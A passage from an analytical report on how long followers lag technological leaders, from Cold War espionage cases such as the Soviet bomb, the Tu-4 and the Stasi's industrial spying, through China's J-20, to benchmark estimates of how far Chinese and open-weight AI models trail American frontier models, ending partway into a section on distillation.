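These figures don't fit together well. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, by Justin Bronk of the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that production rose from about 20 J-20s a year in 2020 to about 120 a year in late 2025. At that rate, the fleet would have grown from 300 to about 420 in a year. Reaching 500 would have required faster production or a large stock of finished aircraft awaiting delivery in 2025. The defence news site 19FortyFive reports that the figure of 120 is also disputed. But even the lower estimates imply that China has built far more J-20s than the 187 F-22s the United States built.

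That comparison somewhat overstates China's position, because the United States chose to stop building F-22s and has since bought several hundred F-35s. A forecast by Doug Wickert, an American general, is a better measure. He predicted that by 2027 China would outnumber the American forces stationed west of the international date line by about five to three in stealth fighters of this generation, and by twelve to one in modern fighters overall. Those ratios exclude American aircraft based elsewhere, which could reinforce the region in a war.

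Quality is harder to judge from outside. RUSI considers the J-20 of 2020 relatively immature and the current version, the J-20A, technologically mature. The head of the US Air Force in the Pacific said in 2022 that the J-20 was not a major worry, but that his service had had little chance to assess it.

The engine is the best test of the 2019 forecast because Gilli and Gilli emphasized it and outsiders can identify engines from photographs. China has replaced the Russian engines in its production J-20s with its own WS-10 series. The more powerful WS-15, which should allow supercruise, has taken much longer. A prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023. But Newdick (2026) reported in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that the two J-20As observers identified rehearsing on 4 December 2026 for the Zhuhai air show still had WS-10s. It is unclear how many J-20s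 fly with the WS-15. China may still be having trouble with it, or may think the later WS-10s are good enough.

Chinese state media are more positive. In *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*, Li (2026) quotes a commentator who says the domestic engines already let the aircraft sustain supersonic speed. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 2024 report on China, which, according to the defence publisher Janes, described supercruise as something the J-20 might gain from the WS-15. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon expects gradual progress on engines and finds that China still relies on foreign suppliers for some aircraft and helicopter engines, although its total arms imports fell by two-thirds in five years. China has therefore become much less dependent on foreign suppliers,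 but it has not clearly matched the F-22's engine, which entered service 21 years ago.

China has meanwhile moved on to other aircraft, including the J-35, a smaller stealth fighter that was almost certainly still in low-rate production in late 2025, according to RUSI. The carrier Fujian launched a J-35 by electromagnetic catapult during sea trials, which made China the second country with a carrier-based stealth fighter (Balestrieri 2026, *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters and the US Built*). In 2019 China's carrier fighter was the J-15, a copy of a Soviet-era design that could take off from a ski-jump with either only half its fuel or only four missiles.

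In December 2024 two Chinese companies flew prototypes of next-generation fighters, and the Pentagon expects such aircraft to be in service by 2035. These can hardly be copies of an American aircraft in service, because the United States has not yet fielded a fighter of that generation. A prototype is much easier to build than a reliable fleet, but these flights suggest that Chinese designers now have considerable experience of their own, which Gilli and Gilli said a follower would have to acquire. Their account of how followers learn can be right even if the American lead turns out to be shorter than their readers expected.

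### Missiles and ships

China has done better with missiles than with engines. The Pentagon rates many of its missiles as comparable to those of the best producers and calls its hypersonic arsenal the world's leading. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the DF-27, a ballistic missile that can attack ships and has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. RUSI finds that at least two Chinese air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17, significantly outrange their American and European equivalents. In May 2025, Pakistani fighters using the export version of the PL-15 shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales, at what RUSI calls unprecedented distances.

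Gilli and Gilli had allowed for some of this. They described missiles as comparatively cheap and unsophisticated, and noted that China had given them more attention than aircraft during the Cold War. That description doesn't fit the PL-15, which carries an advanced radar. China's long experience with missiles explains the PL-15 better and is consistent with the rest of their theory.

Shipbuilding fits Gilli and Gilli's argument less well, because they claimed that commercial and naval shipbuilding now have little to offer each other. China builds more commercial ships than any other country, and the Pentagon reports that its new yards are meant to raise both commercial and naval output. China commissioned a larger type of frigate in early 2025, and its navy aims to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035. A strong civilian industry evidently helps a country build hulls and produce ships in volume.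 It may help much less with the quiet propulsion and sensors that submarines need, the kind of technology Gilli and Gilli mainly had in mind.

Some Chinese failures have causes other than complexity. The Pentagon links corruption in procurement to faulty lids on missile silos, and possibly to the sinking of the first Zhou-class submarine at its pier before sea trials. In January 2025 Chinese authorities placed the J-20's lead designer under investigation. Where money went missing or officials approved bad equipment, slow progress is weak evidence that the technology was hard to copy.

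The number of fighters China has may matter more for restraining the United States than whether the J-20 equals the F-22. RUSI concludes that the traditional Western edge in the air is no longer guaranteed in the Indo-Pacific, citing, among other things, the size of the Chinese fleet, its long-range missiles, better-trained pilots, and a network of radar aircraft and satellites that helps find targets. Geography matters too, because Chinese missiles threaten the tankers, carriers and forward bases that American fighters would depend on. China has weakened the American position near the Chinese coast even though it apparently still lacks the engine it set out to build. But this took more than twenty years, and for about a decade of that time the United States had the world's only operational stealth fighter.

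## How much time espionage has saved followers

Chinese hackers copied stealth fighter designs from the Pentagon, but the J-20 took about twenty years. Some earlier copyists gained more. The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb and the bomber that had carried it, and the Soviet bloc copied IBM's mainframe computers. East Germany recorded its industrial spying so thoroughly that economists could later estimate its value.

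The time saved is the difference between when a follower reached the leader's level and when it would have got there without the theft. Nobody can observe the second date, so every figure is an estimate. The saving depends heavily on how much work the stolen material left for the follower to do.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. It was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Soviet intelligence had received from two physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They were Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had come with the British team, and Ted Hall, who offered his services at 19. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet intelligence obtained a total of about 10,000 pages from American nuclear research, including methods of separating uranium and designs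 for the separation plant.

A bomb must bring its nuclear fuel together quickly, before the heat of the chain reaction blows it apart. A gun that fires one piece into another is fast enough for highly enriched uranium. Plutonium made in a reactor starts reacting too early for that, so explosives have to squeeze it evenly from all sides, which is much harder to design. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study and learned of the problem from Fuchs. By October 1945, Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the project, had a detailed plan of the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

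But the design didn't help with the shortage of uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would find enough. A search party found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for or mining uranium.

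Making the bomb's fuel was slow too. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, took about three years to reach its first test. The Soviet crash programme took four even with the drawings, although it had to work in a country devastated by war.

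Secrecy and mistrust also made the stolen information less useful. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap. Kurchatov later had to hide the spies' role from most of his colleagues. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) describes how he suggested promising lines of research and let the physicists do the work themselves.

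Estimates of the time saved run from nothing to about three years. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which means the intelligence saved two to three years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to the newspaper story *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, also said one or two years, "at most", in an interview in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). The historian Michael Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the Soviets saved any time, because they checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that the spies spared them a good deal of uncertainty.

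Dean could see little of the programme he was judging, and Flerov had reason to play down the spies' contribution. Holloway knew the history best, but his date is an informed judgement rather than a calculation. It is still plausible, because without the stolen plutonium design the Soviets might have fallen back on the simpler uranium gun, for which they had no fuel until 1951. But they might also have worked out the plutonium design themselves while the reactors were being fixed, in which case the theft saved less time. If espionage saved about one to three years, the Soviet lag without it would have been five to seven years instead of four.

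### The Tu-4 bomber

The Soviet Union did not need spies to get the American B-29 bomber. In 1944 three B-29s, damaged or stranded during raids on Japanese targets, landed near Vladivostok, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly and gave him two years. Tupolev's own long-range bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

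According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and flew the third. They measured, weighed and photographed thousands of parts and analysed what each was made of. American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants gave them particular trouble.

Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses and could not match the American sheet. A slightly thicker sheet would add weight and a slightly thinner one might be too weak, so engineers had to work out the strength each part needed before choosing a thickness. They kept the aircraft within 1% of its planned weight. Suppliers lobbied to use their own parts, but Tupolev mostly refused, because changing one part could force changes in others. He also feared that Beria might treat a harmless change as treason.

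The engine could have been a serious obstacle, but Soviet factories had built engines under licence from the American firm Wright for years, and a suitable Soviet engine was available. The electronics were harder because the B-29's gunners aimed remotely using analogue computers, which used parts that Soviet industry had never made.

The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, less than two years after Stalin's order, and by 1950 more than 270 were in service. The magazine judges that without it the Soviet Union could not have delivered nuclear weapons for many years. That estimate is vague, but Tupolev's difficulties with his own bomber make a saving of at least a few years believable. This is consistent even with Gilli and Gilli's argument, because the B-29 was complex for its time but simple enough for engineers to learn most of what they needed by taking one apart.

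The B-29 was soon out of date. It had first flown in September 1942, so the Soviet copy, the Tu-4, was four years and eight months behind. Seven months after the Tu-4's first flight, Boeing flew the B-47, a jet bomber. In October 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped sending them by day. A Tu-4 first dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test that same month, which showed that the Soviet air force had a working nuclear bomber, though of an obsolete type.

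Tupolev's comparable jet bomber, the Tu-16, first flew in April 1952, four years and four months after the B-47, so copying the B-29 had hardly shortened the Soviet lag in the next generation of bombers. But it may have kept the lag from growing, since Soviet industry learned from the project how to make modern materials and electronics and how to coordinate hundreds of factories.

### The IBM System/360

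Copying computers served the follower's own industry less well. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could run the same programs. Computers in the Soviet bloc were often incompatible with one another, and programs for them were scarce. In 1969 the Soviet Union and five of its allies agreed to build a common family modelled on IBM's. They would get a proven design and, because their machines would be compatible with IBM's, a large stock of existing software.

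The first of the new computers appeared in about 1972. By then IBM had announced its next family, the System/370, so customers in the bloc were getting a design from the previous generation. The engineers later copied the System/370 too. They could not improve the design much, because a change that stopped IBM's programs from running would have defeated the purpose of copying it.

The decision also took people and factories away from the bloc's own designs. Sergei Lebedev, who led the design of the BESM-6, one of the best Soviet computers of the 1960s, opposed the decision. Some original work continued, particularly for the armed forces, but most civilian development followed IBM. It is hard to know whether the bloc would have done better with its own designs. It would have had to write far more software, and its electronics industry was behind in any case. The IBM design probably gave the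 bloc useful computers sooner, but it also tied the bloc to IBM's choices.

East Germany was especially good at this kind of copying. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) reports that by 1970 its experts had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360. By 1973 the state firm Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year.

Memory chips were harder to copy. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi, East Germany's security service, for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. During 1988 its agents supplied a memory chip, information on how to manufacture advanced circuits, and finally the technology for the one-megabit chip. But making millions of chips takes equipment and experience that a sample doesn't provide. The historian Kristie Macrakis, in comments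 reposted by the security news site OODA Loop, said East German espionage succeeded with the IBM 360 and then "hit a wall" with advanced computing.

### What the Stasi's spying was worth

Case studies can't show whether a whole economy gains from theft, because historians write about the most striking examples. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson instead used a database from the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, which had logged almost every scientific and technical item its informants sent from the West, with the date, the source and keywords describing it. The database survived the end of East Germany and lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 of them to 16 industrial sectors.

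They compared these reports with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, which economists often use as a stand-in for technology. Writing W for West Germany's productivity in a sector and E for East Germany's, their main equation is roughly

change in ln(W/E) = ρS + ηP − θ ln(W/E) + sector and year effects

The change is over the next three years. S is the number of items received in the previous three years per million euros of East German output, and P is the difference between West and East in patent applications, also relative to output. The third term lets a sector that is further behind catch up faster. If ρ is negative, sectors that received more stolen information narrowed the gap more than otherwise expected.

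In the 2017 version, ρ is −0.049, so a one-standard-deviation increase in information (about 1.4 items per million euros) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) gives the figure from the later, published version as 7.3. The items the Stasi graded "very valuable", only 2.8% of those it assessed, had by far the largest effect.

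The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version puts East German productivity at about 35% of West German productivity in 1989, which implies about 30% without the spying.

East German productivity rose by an average of about 4.6% every three years in the 2017 data, so a gain of 15% is worth roughly nine years of growth at that pace. This estimate is surprisingly large for two decades of spying and mixes figures from two versions of the study, so it shouldn't be given much weight. It also measures the efficiency of whole industries, not how soon East Germany could build a particular machine.

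Glitz and Meyersson used two methods to check whether spying and productivity might have moved together for some other reason, such as the Stasi sending more spies into industries it expected to catch up anyway. They first looked only at variation that came from informants who were already working in 1970, and then at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, although the differences were not statistically significant. If the database merely reflected changes in West German industry, the reports might also have seemed to help other developed countries catch up with West Germany, but Glitz and Meyersson found no clear sign of this in 18 such countries.

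These checks make it fairly likely that spying raised productivity, but the size of the effect is less certain. The study covers only 16 sectors and compares a planned economy with a market one. Western embargoes had also blocked many legal ways to get technology. A country that can buy machines, hire foreign engineers and license patents would probably gain less from stealing.

The spying was cheap. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports an estimated return of about 10 billion euros a year. A former head of the foreign intelligence branch said its annual operating budget in the late 1980s was only 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget may well exclude salaries, and it certainly excludes any harm to East Germany's own research.

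That harm could have been considerable, because sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 estimates, one standard deviation more information reduced applications by about half the East German average. Some of the drop may reflect secrecy, since a firm can hardly patent a process it has stolen, but it fits Macrakis's view that theft was displacing research. She considers the programme a failure because secrecy conflicted with the openness science needs. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success because productivity rose even after allowing for the lost research. Meyersson nevertheless called it a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader", and Macrakis agrees on that point.

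Theft can also narrow a gap by slowing the leader. Glitz and Meyersson found no such effect on West Germany, whose firms hardly competed with East German ones. The damage can be much greater when firms compete in the same market. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied publicly disclosed cases against American firms, most of which benefited China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40%, while failed attempts had no effect. American exports in the affected industries also fell, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China had gained international market share as a result. The export figures are less certain than those for firms, but they suggest that a thief can hurt the leader without getting much closer to the leader's old position.

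### Why the best thieves were already close

The clearest evidence that theft most helps followers who are already close to the leader comes from East Germany. Where East Germany was furthest behind the West, the estimated effect of stolen information was indistinguishable from zero. In the quarter of cases where it was closest, the estimate was about twelve times as large. A simple advantage of backwardness would predict the opposite. The pattern probably reflects absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge.

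Espionage helped the Soviets more where they already had expertise. In 1941, two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. They worked from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, had openly published, and they finished before any secret British or American work reached Moscow. When the intelligence arrived, Kurchatov could tell that good physicists had written it. Tupolev likewise had an aircraft industry with years of experience building American engines. Where the Soviets had no such base, as with uranium enrichment, they had to wait until 1951 despite having the stolen reports.

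Espionage gives a follower only what the leader has already developed. About two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could match to a sector concerned computers and electronics, yet West Germany's productivity lead in that sector grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. They estimate that without the spying it would have reached 562%. East Germany was learning quickly, but Western firms were advancing faster, and it needed a constant supply of new secrets just to fall behind more slowly. After reunification in 1990 the supply stopped, and East German firms had to compete with Western ones that had spent those decades doing their own research.

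## How far AI followers are behind

Historians can only estimate how far the Soviet bloc trailed the West in computing. Lags in AI are easier to measure because developers release new models every few weeks, and testers can give the leader's and follower's models the same tasks. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and eight months, and they depend a lot on the test. Even eight months is very short compared with the lags in bombers or jet engines, but it gives a leader far more time than two months would.

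### How to measure a lag

An analyst takes the follower's score on some test and finds the date when the leader first reached it. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common footing. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, with 337 points. Its lag works out as follows:

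- Claude Fable 5.1, from the American developer Anthropic, had reached that level on 1 September.
- Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag that day was 64 days.
- By 3 December another 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had done better, so the lag was 93 days.

K3.1 Pro was as good in December as in November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. The gap on 3 December was 31 points, because Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

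A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had improved on K3 in between, the lag would have grown to about 195 days before dropping to 64, and would have averaged nearly five months. The true average was probably somewhat lower, because another Chinese firm, Z.ai, released its strong GLM-5.3 in the meantime. Even so, launch-day figures understate how far behind followers usually are.

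Launch-day lags have also varied a lot. Raschka finds lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from the American company Meta; 130 days for DeepSeek-R1; and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026.

A follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models, so the analyst has to choose which model to measure the lag from. Raschka uses the first one that equals or beats the follower, which gives the shorter lag. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reports both lags in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and also fits a trend line through each country's scores. The trend line is less sensitive to the timing of a single release, but it is slow to show a real change of pace.

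### The main estimates

Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Its average lag for open-weight models in 2026 is four months, although most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The two figures are compatible because the seven-month average includes earlier years, when Chinese developers were much further behind and some of the best open-weight models, such as Llama, were American.

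The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to all the results. It then puts ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

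Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The July tests left out abstract reasoning, on which V4 had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79% in the spring, so the two assessments do not show that China had gained two months.

Hacking is worth measuring separately because a lead there could matter directly in a conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, models get five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the other, they must break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Epoch AI has since built a hacking version of its own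 index and reports the result in *Open-weight models*.

| Evaluator | Follower | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | general ability | average 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models, from January 2026 | general ability | average 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | four fields | about 6 months |
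| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | hacking | 4 months on short tasks, up to 7 on the long attack |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | general ability | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so followers seem to have gained ground in hacking over the following year. That gain may not last, because two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched only models that came before them. Epoch AI's longer figure in October could mean followers were struggling to repeat those jumps, but it comes from different tests, so it's weak evidence that the lag has grown.

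### How the yardstick changes the answer

Artificial Analysis also publishes a better-known Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that the company chooses. In late April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). After the company revised the index in June, the same models scored 43 and 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap doubled from 6 points to 12, though neither model had changed.

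Revisions also change the gap between the leaders. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Under a later version, it gives them 50 and 47. Raschka warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed, so he used the Progress Index for his lags. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version in use in late 2026 draws on nine tests and gives office work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. Someone who cared mostly about science could reasonably choose other weights and get a different gap.

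Estimates of the lag differ most for Kimi K3. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, close behind both. From that score, scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Raschka's method, applied to the Progress Index from the same company, gives about three months.

The blogger also used early results to estimate K3's ECI at 155.5, with a likely range of 154 to 158. That puts it level with models OpenAI released in February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

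The indices disagree partly because they measure different things. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a measure of everyday usefulness and points out that computer-use tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of it at the time. For the ECI, Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so a model gains little by doing well on easy tests. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

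The ECI is probably the better guide to general ability. But the danger from an unchecked leader would come from particular abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, and tests of those abilities are more useful for judging that danger than any average. K3 looked much weaker on hacking than on the Intelligence Index. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of the flaws, on average, into attacks that let the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while K3 did so with none.

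### The gap in points since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on the ECI when it came out in March 2023. The leading score was about 154 in December 2025 and reached 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leading score rose 28 points in the first 33 months and 20 in the next 11, so the pace roughly doubled. As a result, a four-month lag that used to mean a gap of roughly three and a half points now means about seven.

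The table below compares leading models from each country. The scores up to April 2026 come from Epoch AI, and the figure for Kimi K3 is the blogger's estimate.

| Date | Chinese model | American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), 142.2 | o3, 147.3 | 5.1 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 1.6 |
| 18 November 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7.6 |
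| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, about 155.5 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | about 4.5 |

The gap has mostly stayed between four and eight points, with no clear trend. It nearly closed in July 2025, then widened by six points in four months as American firms released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and Chinese scores hardly moved. Even this widening is uncertain, because the margin of error on a single score typically runs from about three points below to seven or eight above.

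The gap at the end of 2026 is harder to estimate. K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Epoch AI is 99% confident that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, is more capable than Fable 5.1. If K3.1 Pro is about as good as Fable 5.1 on the ECI too, it trails Fable 5.2 by more than five points. It may trail by much more, since K3 did worse on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis indices.

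### What the measurements miss

These lags are measured between public releases, but developers have their models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would add six weeks to the lag of any follower that matched it. But followers have unreleased models too, so the measured lag is too short only to the extent that leaders hold models back longer. scaling01 thinks they do, partly because American developers test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests that this could add about a month. The figure is a guess, though the direction seems right. A leader might also withhold its best model for much longer, in which case public scores would be a poor guide to the true lag.

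Leaders can also withdraw a model. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in June 2026, Fable 5 had the top score but was unavailable. Leaving it out cut the gap between the leader and Kimi K2.6 from 17 points to 13, although Anthropic presumably still had the model. CAISI partly avoids this sort of problem by measuring the abilities of the latest American models with some safeguards switched off, which is closer to what the developer can use than to what a customer gets.

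Followers may also do better on familiar tests than on new ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found eight months. The two models' scores show where the difference came from:

- On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 81%.
- On PortBench, a test of translating programs between languages that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

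CAISI chose its set of tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. A developer can get this pattern by training towards public tests, or by reporting only the ones its model does well on. Training on the outputs of American models might also contribute.

Some of the difference arises because some tests are too easy for both models. On three school mathematics competitions, V4 scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100%. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how much better one model is, so an old test can make a follower look close even if nobody has trained a model for it.

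K3's result on *AA-Briefcase* is also a good counterexample to the view that Chinese scores are mostly test preparation. The test consists of long office projects in which a model must work through thousands of files and produce documents and spreadsheets. Because the test is private, Moonshot could not have trained on its tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1,543, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. K3 was slow, though, at nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

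Reliability over long tasks is the most important thing that short public tests don't measure. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a 32-step task about 19% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it will finish the 32-step task about 72% of the time. Two models can therefore look almost equal on short questions but differ greatly on work that takes days.

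The hacking tests are consistent with this. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on AISI's short tasks and by up to seven on the network attack, although AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but the difference would matter a lot to a military planner who needs the attack to work on a particular night.

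Some biases work against the followers. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The test setup can also affect scores by more than the difference being measured. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Capability scores also leave out price, and some followers are much cheaper. A full run at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far, but a user could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

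### Nearly level, or slipping?

The case that China had nearly caught up was strongest just after K3 came out. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. K3 was within three points of the leader on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on a test of automating office software. This view later gained some support, as K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for K3.

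But K3's ranking was partly due to timing. Anthropic and OpenAI released much stronger models within a few months, and by November the leading ECI score was 14 points higher than in June. Within hours of the launch, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 would do real work, and the hacking results a week later confirmed this in at least one field.

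Others think the followers are losing ground. The technology news site The Decoder covered CAISI's spring evaluation under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, scaling01 found that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by about 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. On those trends no Chinese developer would catch Anthropic, although Z.ai was improving slightly faster than OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag also rose, from an average of three months and 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in 2026.

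None of this evidence shows that the lag is growing. Increases of one month and one point are too small to establish a trend when single scores are uncertain by several points. CAISI's eight-month estimate covers one Chinese model at one time, and CAISI measured a shorter lag for the next one it tested. AISI's results for 2025 and 2026 suggest that the lag shortened, and they are the only ones here where the same evaluator compared successive followers on the same kind of hacking task.

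The lag on general tests has most likely stayed at roughly three to eight months, with K3 and K3.1 Pro near the bottom of that range. The followers have had to improve very quickly just to keep the lag from growing.

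## Training on a leader's outputs

Chinese developers have stayed roughly three to eight months behind the American frontier while spending far less on compute. American companies and officials often attribute this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The method works, and major AI companies routinely use it on their own models. How much a follower gains from a rival's model is harder to establish, because even a well-taught student needs a lot of expensive training afterwards.

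### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. A network that sorts images gives a probability to every possible answer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information that an ordinary label leaves out. For example, a good network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake one for a carrot.

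The teacher computes a score zₖ for each option k and turns the scores into probabilities:

qₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

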